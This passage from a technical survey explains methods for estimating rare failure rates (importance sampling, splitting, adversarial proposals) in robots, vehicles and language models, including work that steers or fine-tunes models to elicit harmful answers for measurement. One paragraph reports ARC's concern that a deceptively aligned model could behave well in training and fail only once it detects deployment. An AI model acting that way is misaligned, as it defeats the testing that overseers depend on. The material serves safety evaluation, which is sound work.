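Because the hazard rate becomes roughly constant almost immediately in this example, it is much better to estimate the risk of a 1,000-step episode and then use that estimate to calculate the total risk over 10,000 episodes.

Making failures more common does not always improve a proposal. If the analyst also raised the chance of a near-miss from 0.001 to 0.1, about 99.99% of episodes would fail. But nearly all would fail early, and a typical estimate from 1,000 episodes would be less than a tenth of the true rate.

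### Fitting a proposal to failures

The cross-entropy method starts with a simple family of proposals, such as Gaussian disturbances with an adjustable mean and spread, and moves towards the ideal proposal in stages:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal.
2. Rank them by how close they came to failure.
3. Treat the closest 10%, say, as failures. If more than 10% really failed, use all the real failures instead.
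4. Fit the next proposal to these runs, counting each one in proportion to its weight.

Fitting a Gaussian only requires computing a weighted average and a weighted variance. The procedure repeats until the runs reach real failures. It needs a measure of closeness to failure, which the three-state example lacks.

The simplest proposal shifts the random disturbances by the same amount in every state. A state-dependent proposal can push a pendulum further left when it leans left and further right when it leans right, and can apply no shift when failure is out of reach. The ideal proposal behaves this way, and it avoids most of the wasted shifts. Researchers usually represent a state-dependent proposal with a neural network and often train it by reinforcement learning, treating the disturbances as the agent's actions.

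A fitted proposal can also be too narrow. If a Gaussian proposal has half the variance of the original disturbance or less, its weights have infinite variance. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, 2026) first search for failure regions, then separately fit a final proposal that is restricted so that the variance is finite. They caution that a finite variance can still be too large for the available number of runs.

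### Keeping some of the original process

A defensive mixture draws some runs from the original process and the rest from the fitted proposal. If a fraction 1 − α of whole runs comes from the original process, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), however long the runs are. With half the runs from each, the largest possible weight is 2.

The half-and-half mixture prevents enormous weights but can still miss failures that the fitted proposal overlooks. Suppose the proposal overlooks a type of failure that occurs in 5 out of 100,000 episodes. A batch of 1,000 episodes from the mixture has only a 2.5% chance of including one. In the other 97.5% of batches, the estimate leaves out that risk. When such a failure does appear, it has a weight of 2 and adds 0.002 to the estimate, 40 times its true contribution.

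Mixing at every step limits the weights much less tightly. If the proposal keeps 1% of the original distribution at each step, no single step's ratio can exceed 100, but the limit on the weight of a 40-step run is 100⁴⁰.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) combines cross-entropy fitting with a defensive mixture to measure rare errors by language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) creates a proposal distribution by altering the language model's parameters.

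### Learning from weaker agents

An early application to reinforcement learning dealt with failures where a successful run doesn't show how close it came to failing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that was trained to stand for 300,000 episodes and then fell in about one episode in 110,000. Fitting a proposal distribution to its own falls would have taken more episodes than training it. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict the risk from each starting posture.

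They then tested the final agent mostly from risky postures. Their proposal changed only how each run started, not the randomness that followed, so the ideal formula above does not apply. The variance is smallest when the proposal samples each start in proportion to its original probability times the square root of its failure risk. If two postures were originally equally likely but one is 100 times as risky, the proposal should therefore sample the riskier one 10 times as often.

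| | Humanoid | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Ordinary episodes to estimate the risk within a factor of three | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Episodes to estimate it with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the estimates in the last two rows were within a factor of three 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the effort needed to find a failure about 3,100-fold, but the effort needed to estimate the risk only 34-fold. The second reduction was smaller because an estimate has to account for all the postures that can lead to a fall, while finding a failure requires only one.

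The method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors. If the predictor underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, the estimate will usually be too low. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary sampling alongside, which at most doubles the number of episodes needed. Choosing the starting condition helps only if some are riskier than others, so it would save nothing in the three-state example, where every episode starts in the same state.

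### Proposals learned by reinforcement learning

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) alter the disturbances throughout the run. Their algorithm treats the environment as an adversary. After every step, it updates its estimate of the chance of failure and uses that estimate to tilt the next disturbances as in the ideal formula. A minimum probability keeps each step's ratio bounded.

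In the researchers' hardest test, a car turned left across the path of another car and crashed with a probability of 1.70 in a million. The learned adversary caused a crash in 75% of episodes, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes. The researchers compare that figure with 1.76 million ordinary episodes, but those are only enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

The estimates were also imprecise: their typical error over five repetitions was 3.07 in a million, larger than the true rate. Ordinary sampling would achieve the same error with about 180,000 episodes, so the saving is closer to 180-fold than 1,800-fold. A cross-entropy method also caused many crashes in this test, yet its estimates were practically zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash.

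This problem is clearer in experiments by Corso and colleagues, who simulated a controller balancing a pendulum for 20 steps under random pushes. The pendulum fell, either left or right, in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs per estimate, ordinary sampling produced one failure on average, and the estimates had an average error of about 100%.

A single learned Gaussian proposal gave estimates 51% too low, because it tended to find only one direction of fall. The estimates varied by only about 2 percentage points over ten repetitions, so repeating the estimate did not reveal the error. Using two proposals, so that each could cover one direction, reduced the average error to 10%. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 3 million runs to match that accuracy. The reference value itself has an error of about 10%, because it came from 5 million ordinary runs with about 98 failures. Adding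 a defensive mixture did not help, and early trials with many disturbance variables failed.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses problems with longer runs and more variables. Neural networks set the mean and spread of the disturbances at each step based on the current state. They learn from a pool of runs that gradually comes to resemble the failures. New runs enter the pool at random, and are more likely to do so if they are close to failure and probable under the original process. Near-failures count partially, so the networks can start learning before any run fails.

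The table shows the average error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Steps | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy, same distribution in every state | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
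| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The two older methods were sometimes worse than ordinary sampling. In the F-16 test, the new proposal learned to add errors to the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

The reference values came from 10 million ordinary runs, so they have errors of 4% to 7%. This is why such experiments rarely involve failures much rarer than one in 100,000. For rates of one in a billion, ordinary sampling could not supply a reference value, and the experiments above do not show how accurate the methods would be.

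### A four-legged robot on rough ground

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure whether further training had made several robot policies safer. One policy controlled a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot. Before that training, it failed in about 0.036% of runs, or once in 2,800, so observing 100 failures without importance sampling would take about 280,000 runs.

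The researchers trained a network to score how risky each of 10,000 possible bumps or dips in the ground would be at that moment. If the highest score exceeded 0.3, the proposal chose the next bump or dip in proportion to the scores, mixed with a 1% share of uniform sampling. It sampled uniformly, as the original process did, if no score exceeded 0.3 or if a limit on the accumulated weight required it.

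With about 120,000 runs for each policy, the estimated failure rate fell from 0.0358% before the extra training to 0.0147% after it. The original policy failed in at least 681 of its runs, while ordinary sampling would be expected to produce about 43 failures.

The same scoring network guided training, switched between two controllers during operation and shaped the proposal distribution for evaluation. If it gave a dangerous kind of terrain a low score, training would neglect that terrain and evaluation could undersample it too. Falling back to uniform sampling when all scores are low reduces this risk but does not remove it.

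The researchers also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7% from 50 weighted trials, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. Because the weights were unequal, those trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

### Certifying a set of starting conditions

The studies so far estimate the chance of failure, but a safety case may need an upper limit on it with a stated confidence. The usual limits for counted failures do not apply to the weighted scores used in importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that does. It bounds the chance of failure in a more realistic simulation, for a set of starting conditions classified as safe using a simplified model.

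They learn where in the set failures are likely and draw a share α of the starts from that region, with the rest from the original distribution. This caps the weights at W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the chance of failure is then at most

average score + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the scores and N is the number of runs. A good proposal lowers V and tightens the limit.

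In a test of adaptive cruise control, the simplified model assumed the car could brake harder than it actually could, and the true chance of a collision was 0.845%. The new limit approached this value much faster than the standard limit from ordinary runs. That advantage must eventually shrink, because a fixed share of starts still comes from the original distribution and most of those score zero, which keeps V above zero.

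In a test on a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs with importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling. The gain is small, and ordinary sampling can easily measure a failure this common.

For much rarer failures, the formula can be worse than ordinary sampling. With the drone settings and a million runs, its last term alone is 0.00004, so it cannot certify a lower risk. A million ordinary runs without a failure would give an upper limit on the risk of 0.000014 at the same confidence.

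### The likeliest failure and the total risk

Adaptive stress testing also trains an adversary to control the disturbances, but it aims to find the most likely sequence that causes a failure. The adversary earns a bonus for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. Aviation researchers have used the method to find weaknesses in collision-avoidance systems.

The probability of the most likely failure can be far lower than the total risk. In the three-state example, the most likely failing run takes two steps and has a probability of one in ten million. Failure at almost any other time in a 1,000-step episode is nearly as likely, so the total risk is about 1,000 times higher. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that people may mistake the tiny likelihood of one failure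 for evidence that a system is exceptionally safe.

The adversary's success rate also differs from the system's failure rate. When Lipkis and Agogino tested ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small drones, their trained adversary caused a near-collision in 97% of runs. That figure measures how well the adversary learned to cause near-collisions, not how often drones come too close in normal flight.

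They show how to turn such an adversary into a proposal distribution. At each step, the proposal draws the disturbance from the original distribution with 5% probability, and otherwise from a copy centred on the adversary's choice. They tested this on a simple model of an aircraft landing in gusty wind, whose exact failure probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.5 trillion landings to see one failure. With 25,000 training episodes and 10 million weighted episodes, they estimated the probability as 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³.

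Ordinary sampling could not come close to producing this estimate, but the standard error is large given that the method used 10 million runs on a landing of only about ten steps. Lipkis and Agogino found that partly trained adversaries consistently gave estimates that were too low, and they expect the estimates to get worse over longer horizons.

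## Splitting a rare failure into likelier stages

Splitting copies the runs that have come closest to failure and continues the simulation from there. Unlike importance sampling, which makes failures common by changing the probabilities of random events, it leaves those probabilities unchanged. Corso and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

### The basic algorithm

The analyst first chooses a score that rises as a run approaches failure, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < ⋯ < L_m, the last of which is failure itself. A run reaches a level when its highest score so far passes that level, so

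P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × ⋯ × P(reach L_m, given L_{m−1})

For a robot that fails at a tilt of 29 degrees, the score could be the tilt and the levels 10, 15, 20, 25 and 29 degrees. The algorithm then takes five steps:

1. Start 1,000 runs in the usual way, and continue each until it reaches the first level or ends safely.
2. Save the complete state of each run that reaches the level, including the time left.
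3. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, and continue each until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last level.
5. Multiply together the shares of runs that succeeded at each stage.

If each of the five stages uses 1,000 runs and a tenth of them reach the next level, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The squared relative error of each stage is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. If the stages are independent, these add up to about 0.045, which gives a relative error of 21%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision. Splitting uses 5,000 runs, 4,000 of which start partway through.

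The number of stages matters little unless it is very small. Dividing the same 5,000 runs among ten stages would again give an error of about 21%, but two stages would give about 50%.

Real errors are larger because copies of the same run share a past. In one small example in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015), all 20 final runs descended from only two of the original 20. States at the same level can also differ in how likely they are to lead to failure, as when a robot tilting at 15 degrees may be either falling or recovering.

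### Fixed numbers of copies and RESTART

The version above, with the same number of runs at every stage, is called fixed effort. The analyst can instead split each run that reaches a level into a fixed number of copies. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) sets the number of copies to the inverse of the stage probability, which would be ten here, so that the number of runs stays roughly steady. Making 20 copies would double the number of runs at each of the four intermediate levels, leaving 16 times as many at the end, while making five would leave a sixteenth as many.

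RESTART, a variant from 1991, splits a run into R copies whenever it rises past a level. All but one of the copies stop if they fall back below that level. Each failure's weight is divided by R for every level passed, so with ten copies at each of four levels, a failure counts as 1/10,000. This method suits long runs that approach failure and recover many times.

### Setting the levels during the simulation

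Good levels are hard to choose in advance, so the adaptive version sets them from the runs themselves. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives two names for this version, adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation.

1. Simulate N runs to the end and record the highest score of each.
2. Set the level at the K-th lowest of these scores.
3. Discard every run at or below the level. Multiply the estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of runs that remain.
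4. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a random survivor, up to the first moment when the survivor's score exceeded the level. Simulate the rest afresh.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply by the share of current runs that fail.

The precision of splitting depends on the score. For K = 1 and large N, *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Gozzo, 2025) shows that the squared relative error lies between ln(1/p)/N and 2(1 − p)/(pN), where p is the failure probability. If p is one in 100,000 and N is 1,000, the relative error is between 11% and 1,400%. In the best case, splitting takes about 11,500 copies in addition to the first 1,000 runs, while ordinary sampling needs 8.7 million runs for the same precision. In the worst case, splitting is less precise than 1,000 ordinary runs, which have a relative error of 1,000%.

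Several runs often have exactly the same score, because a copy inherits its parent's past, which may include the parent's highest score. Handling these ties incorrectly biases the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues tested this on a problem with a true probability of 1.2 in 10 billion. Discarding only one of the tied runs made the estimate 86 times too low, and letting tied runs serve as parents halved the estimate. Gozzo's pseudocode appears to follow this second rule when K = 1, although the paper describes the estimate as unbiased. The bias shrinks as the simulator's time steps get shorter.

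Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied the adaptive method to a simulated self-driving car that changes lanes to avoid an obstacle. The random errors came from a model of the car's perception system, fitted to real sensor data. The score measured how close the car had come to breaking a traffic rule written in formal logic. For a rule that must always hold, the score is the smallest margin so far, updated at each step. The method gave better estimates than ordinary sampling and importance sampling, with fewer simulations.

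### How copies come to differ

In a simulator with random gusts or sensor noise, each copy needs new random numbers from the branching point on. If the software reuses the old random seed, the copy repeats its parent's trajectory.

Some simulators are deterministic once inputs such as the floor's friction, the starting posture and a complete list of gusts are set. A run copied halfway through would continue exactly as the original did, so the analyst slightly perturbs the parent's inputs and reruns the simulation from the start. If the new run still reaches the current level, it replaces the copy of the parent. Otherwise the copy keeps the old inputs.

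The perturbation must preserve the inputs' original distribution. If an input is standard Gaussian, for example, its new value can be 0.8 times the old value plus 0.6 times a fresh draw, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 keeps the variance the same. Repeating the perturbation makes the copies less alike. Corso and colleagues describe this approach, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and cite its use on driving policies with many parameters.

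### Failures without intermediate stages

The three-state example has only one possible intermediate level, the near-miss, and 63% of 1,000-step episodes reach it. The chance of failing after that is about one in 6,300. Estimating this chance to within 10% takes about 633,000 copies, compared with a million ordinary episodes. Splitting therefore saves only about a third of the runs.

RESTART does better because it skips most of the waiting between near-misses, although it doesn't make the last step any likelier. Suppose it splits every near-miss into 1,000 copies. Nearly all of the copies return to normal after one step, and all but one then stop. A thousand episodes produce about 1,000 near-misses, which give a million copies and about 100 failures, each counted as 1/1,000 of a failure. This takes about two million simulated steps instead of a billion.

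RESTART still needs about a million attempts at the fatal jump. If the jump's probability were one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, RESTART would need about 100 billion copies. The importance-sampling proposal from the previous section would still need only about 1,000 episodes, because it raises the chance of the jump to 0.1 whatever the original probability is.

A failure caused by one extreme random draw raises the same difficulty. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) points out that splitting cannot reliably handle such a failure if the simulator draws the value all at once, because there is no halfway point at which to copy the run. Perturbing the inputs can get around this if the score changes gradually with them, for example if a slightly stronger gust gives a slightly higher score.

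### When the score ranks states wrongly

The best score is the chance of failing from the current state in the time left, which is the same quantity F that defines the ideal importance-sampling proposal. In simulations in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), this score kept the variance close to the theoretical best, while some simpler scores did worse.

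Adaptive splitting uses only the ranking of states, so a safety critic that overestimates every risk can still be a good score if it ranks the states correctly. An incorrect ranking is more serious because it can make almost every individual estimate too low, even though Bréhier and colleagues prove that the adaptive estimate is unbiased for any score.

They demonstrate this with a particle that must cross from one valley to another before falling back. The chance of crossing is about 1.7 in a billion, and the upper of the two routes contributes about 70% of that. If the score is the particle's horizontal position, a run doesn't score higher for climbing towards the upper route, so the algorithm tends to discard it early.

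With 100 runs per estimate, 98% of the nonzero estimates then contained only crossings by the lower route. These averaged 0.55 in a billion, about a third of the true value. Fewer than one in 1,000 contained only crossings by the upper route, but these averaged 2,300 in a billion. Those few large estimates make the method unbiased, but an analyst who repeated it 100 times would probably see none of them. When the score was the distance from the starting valley, each route accounted for about half of the nonzero estimates, and the two averages were similar.

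A score based only on a robot's tilt could cause the same error if some falls begin with a slipping foot. Bréhier and colleagues recommend trying several scores and repeating the estimates until their confidence intervals overlap. For a rarer version of the crossing, six million repetitions were not enough to make the intervals overlap.

### Scores that take account of timers

Software can derive a score by searching backwards from failure and counting the fewest events needed to reach it. This works poorly when failure depends on exact timing.

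Dengler and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the example of a computer with a backup battery. The battery fails after 9.8 to 12 time units, and replacing it takes up to 0.1. The mains supply fails after 18 to 20. The system fails only if the mains fails while the battery is out of service. The first battery always fails too early for that, so the battery must fail, be replaced and fail again before the mains fails. A count of events that ignored these times would put the system two events from failure at the start. With the times included, the system is four events from failure if the simulator draws 9.9 for the battery and 19.9 for the mains, and fourteen if it draws 18.4 for the mains.

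The new score includes these timer values. The researchers tested it on a system that fails only if four components fail in a particular order, which happens in about 52 of every 100 million runs. In half an hour, splitting with a simple event count gave an estimate of 71 ± 70 per 100 million, while the best timer-based score gave 43 ± 14. Searching too far back created useless levels that slowed the simulation.

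*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) adds two improvements. The simulator can redraw the time left on each timer, given how long that timer has already run, so that a copy does not reuse its parent's draws. It can also stop any run that no longer has time to fail before the horizon.

The table shows estimated failures per 100 million runs, with 95% confidence intervals, after 20 minutes of computing. The small fault tree is the four-component system. The large one has 12 components, and the third system is a pair of queues in which the second can overflow. All the splitting results use fixed effort with 15 runs per level.

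| Method | Small fault tree | Large fault tree | Two queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 55 ± 14 | No failures | 0.7 ± 0.8 |
| Splitting with an event count | 61 ± 16 | 3.3 ± 4.9 | 1.6 ± 0.6 |
| Score includes timers | 56 ± 3 | 3.0 ± 2.5 | 1.6 ± 0.1 |
| Timers, with redrawing | 53 ± 0.7 | 3.2 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 0.08 |
| Timers and time left, with early stopping | 53 ± 0.4 | 2.7 ± 0.08 | 1.7 ± 0.03 |
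| Reference: 12 hours of ordinary sampling | 52 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

For the small fault tree, the best of these intervals is about 34 times narrower than the one from ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would have to run over 1,000 times as long to match it. In the large tree, the timers have no firm upper limits, so including them in the score helps little. Redrawing them helps much more and works equally well with a simple event count.

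The last two splitting results for the large tree conflict, since their intervals do not overlap. RESTART with the score from the last splitting row gives 3.2 ± 0.14, which also conflicts with the 2.7 from fixed effort. At the speed of the 20-minute test, the 12-hour reference run would have produced only about 14 failures, too few to show which figure is right. According to the 2025 paper, these standard confidence intervals are unsound for rare events, and at least one of the narrow intervals here must miss the true value, either for that reason or by chance.

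### Choosing between splitting and importance sampling

| | Splitting | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What the simulator must allow | Saving and restoring its complete state, or rerunning with perturbed inputs | Changing the random events, with known probabilities before and after |
| What the analyst must supply | A score that ranks states by danger | A proposal that makes every important kind of failure more common |
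| Failures that suit it | Gradual ones with measurable progress | Sudden ones with a known cause |
| Typical cause of a low estimate | The score undervalues one route to failure | The proposal overlooks one kind of failure |

Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that importance sampling works better when a single bad moment causes the failure, but that driving failures often build up from many linked errors. Splitting also avoids the unstable weights that importance sampling produces over long runs, because every copy follows the original probabilities.

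Most forms of splitting can't be used on a physical robot, because engineers can't restore its exact position, speed and motor temperature a thousand times. Software is easier to copy. Testers can save a language-model agent's text and files, for example, but it is much harder to score how close the agent is to deleting a database than to measure a robot's tilt.

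## Estimating rare outputs of language-model agents

A language model is a policy, like a robot's controller. The state is the text in its context, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every token a probability, and the software samples one token and adds it to the text. When an agent uses tools, some tokens form a command, such as a search or a file deletion, and the software adds the tool's output to the text too. An analyst can treat a whole tool call as one step, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

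### Unusual inputs and unlucky sampling

Write D(x) for the probability that the model receives input x in deployment. The overall failure probability is then

P(failure) = Σₓ D(x) × P(failure, given x)

An agent's failure probability can equal one in a million because one input in a million always causes the failure, or because every input causes it once in a million attempts. The difference matters when investigating an incident, because resending the same input will reproduce the failure in the first case but almost certainly won't in the second.

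Researchers usually study variation from inputs and variation from sampling separately. They either make the model always choose its most likely token, so that the same input always gives the same output, or keep the input fixed so that only the sampling varies.

### Estimating the chance of a rare input

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task using a model M, a distribution D over inputs and a yes-or-no test C of the output. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) is "yes" when x is drawn from D, even if ordinary sampling would never find a case. Wu and Hilton use a very simple test, which checks whether the model's next token is a particular target token.

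The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or disconnected English words, in which each token is independent of the others. For each distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would have less than a 1% chance of finding a token with a probability of one in ten million.

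They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the target. The simpler version measures how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's logit on average, and makes the helpful tokens likelier:

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

Here pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, sᵢ(x) is its average effect on the target's logit, and a lower T favors tokens with high sᵢ(x) more strongly. This version treats positions separately, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match. The other version scores whole inputs and explores them with a random walk that changes one token at a time.

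Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a target output without finding an input that produces it. It uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The more successful version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the model picks a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial records, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so some combinations may be much rarer in reality than the method assumes.

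Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods. The importance-sampling method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. A crude extrapolation that fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit barely beat a constant guess.

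This result went against the approach that most interests the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work. ARC still expects extrapolation to matter where searching for inputs is hopeless. Its example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the chance of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

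### Why a one-in-a-billion input can matter

ARC gives three reasons not to ignore a failure that needs a one-in-a-billion input. The model may receive far more inputs in deployment than in training. The mix of inputs may change, by accident or because an attacker chooses them, so that a very rare input becomes common. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only while it seems to be in training, might fail only on inputs that reveal it has been deployed. ARC suggests testing for this with a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability.

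A low estimate is less reassuring the more the input distribution changes after the test. If no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was in the test, the failure probability rises at most k-fold. For example, a risk of one in a billion rises to at most one in 1,000 if no input becomes more than a million times as likely.

A very wide distribution makes k enormous. If a test picks 20 tokens at random from these small models' 48,262-token vocabulary, it has about a 10⁻⁹⁴ chance of producing any particular prompt. A model that failed on that prompt alone would have a measured risk of about 10⁻⁹⁴, far below anything these methods have been able to check. A test distribution closer to real text would help, but Wu and Hilton did not try one.

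### Splitting in activation space

Splitting needs runs that can move gradually towards failure, and text changes only in whole tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, get around this by applying the adaptive algorithm from the previous section to activations, which can change by any amount. Their method takes three steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary inputs, record the activations just before it picks a token, and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them.
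2. Score a population of activations by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. A positive score means that the model would output the target.
3. Run adaptive splitting with this score until the level reaches zero. The copies move in small random steps that follow the fitted distribution and never fall below the current level.

They tested splitting on the same models and distributions as Wu and Hilton. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of quadratic logit decomposition, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates also varied more from token to token. Splitting won or tied at every model size under an error measure that treats overestimates and underestimates roughly alike. Quadratic logit decomposition won under measures that penalize underestimates heavily, because of its upward bias.

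The importance-sampling methods, which ranked first in the earlier study, often failed to find any suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers. A tester who doesn't know those answers can't make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu used a measure that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. This difference may explain much of the change in ranking.

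Splitting gives unbiased estimates only for the fitted distribution, which treats the rescaled activations as independent. Some of the extreme activations that splitting finds may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its estimated probability would have a relative error of 48%.

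### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study unlucky sampling. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without tricks to get around safety training, and collected 10,000 answers to each request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model picks its likeliest tokens | Requests with at least one in 10,000 sampled answers |
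|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful answers may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved.

To estimate the rates with fewer answers, the researchers used importance sampling. They sampled from a proposal, which is the same model with its activations shifted in a direction that makes unsafe answers more likely (activation steering). Two adjustments keep the weights from varying too much. At each token, the proposal mixes the steered model's probabilities with the original ones. After a set number of tokens, it switches back to the original model, so every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. If it switches after 20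 tokens of a 500-token answer, the weight is a product of 20 ratios instead of 500. The researchers chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point with a cross-entropy method on 10% of the requests, then used the same settings for all of them.

With 1,000 answers per request, the weighted estimates mostly agreed with the rates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and they could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to innocent questions, and it saved more samples where the behaviour was rarer.

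The comparison provides little evidence about rates much below one in 10,000. Finding one harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The researchers also excluded requests with no harmful answer in the reference sample. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 therefore has only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference rate will be at least ten times too high. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and these have no reference rate.

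Angell and colleagues then asked another model to reword the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but 19% for the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be almost no help in predicting the risk from users who ask the same thing differently. The researchers also used their estimates to forecast the worst case over unseen queries, much as Jones and colleagues did. The forecast was accurate, but they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were variants of requests already in the test.

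In Pernice and Aranguri's comparison, importance sampling did worse than extrapolating between a safe model and a less safe one. But they drew every token from the less safe model, without mixing in the safe model or switching back to it, so the result doesn't show that importance sampling with a tuned proposal would also do worse.

### Training an altered copy of the model

Steering makes the same adjustment at every token and requires examples of the target behaviour, which are hard to get when that behaviour almost never happens. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal distribution, a method they call Iterative Unalignment.

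A good proposal has to make the event common, and it has to do so evenly. If a share r of the proposal's runs contain the event, then with N runs

(relative error)² = (1 − r + χ²)/(rN)

where χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen. It is zero if the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor. With r at 30% and χ² at zero, an estimate to within 10% takes about 230 runs. If χ² is 9, it takes about 3,200.

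In each round of training, the copy generates 128 short texts. The algorithm adjusts the copy's parameters to increase a guide signal minus a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. It strengthens the penalty when the texts' weights become too uneven. After 300 rounds, the researchers freeze the copy, draw new texts from it and weight them in the usual way.

The guide signal doesn't have to define the event. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could reward delete commands. That would waste some runs on harmless attempts, but the final count excludes those. A signal that left out one way of deleting data would be worse, because the copy might almost never delete data that way and the estimate would usually be too low.

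### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

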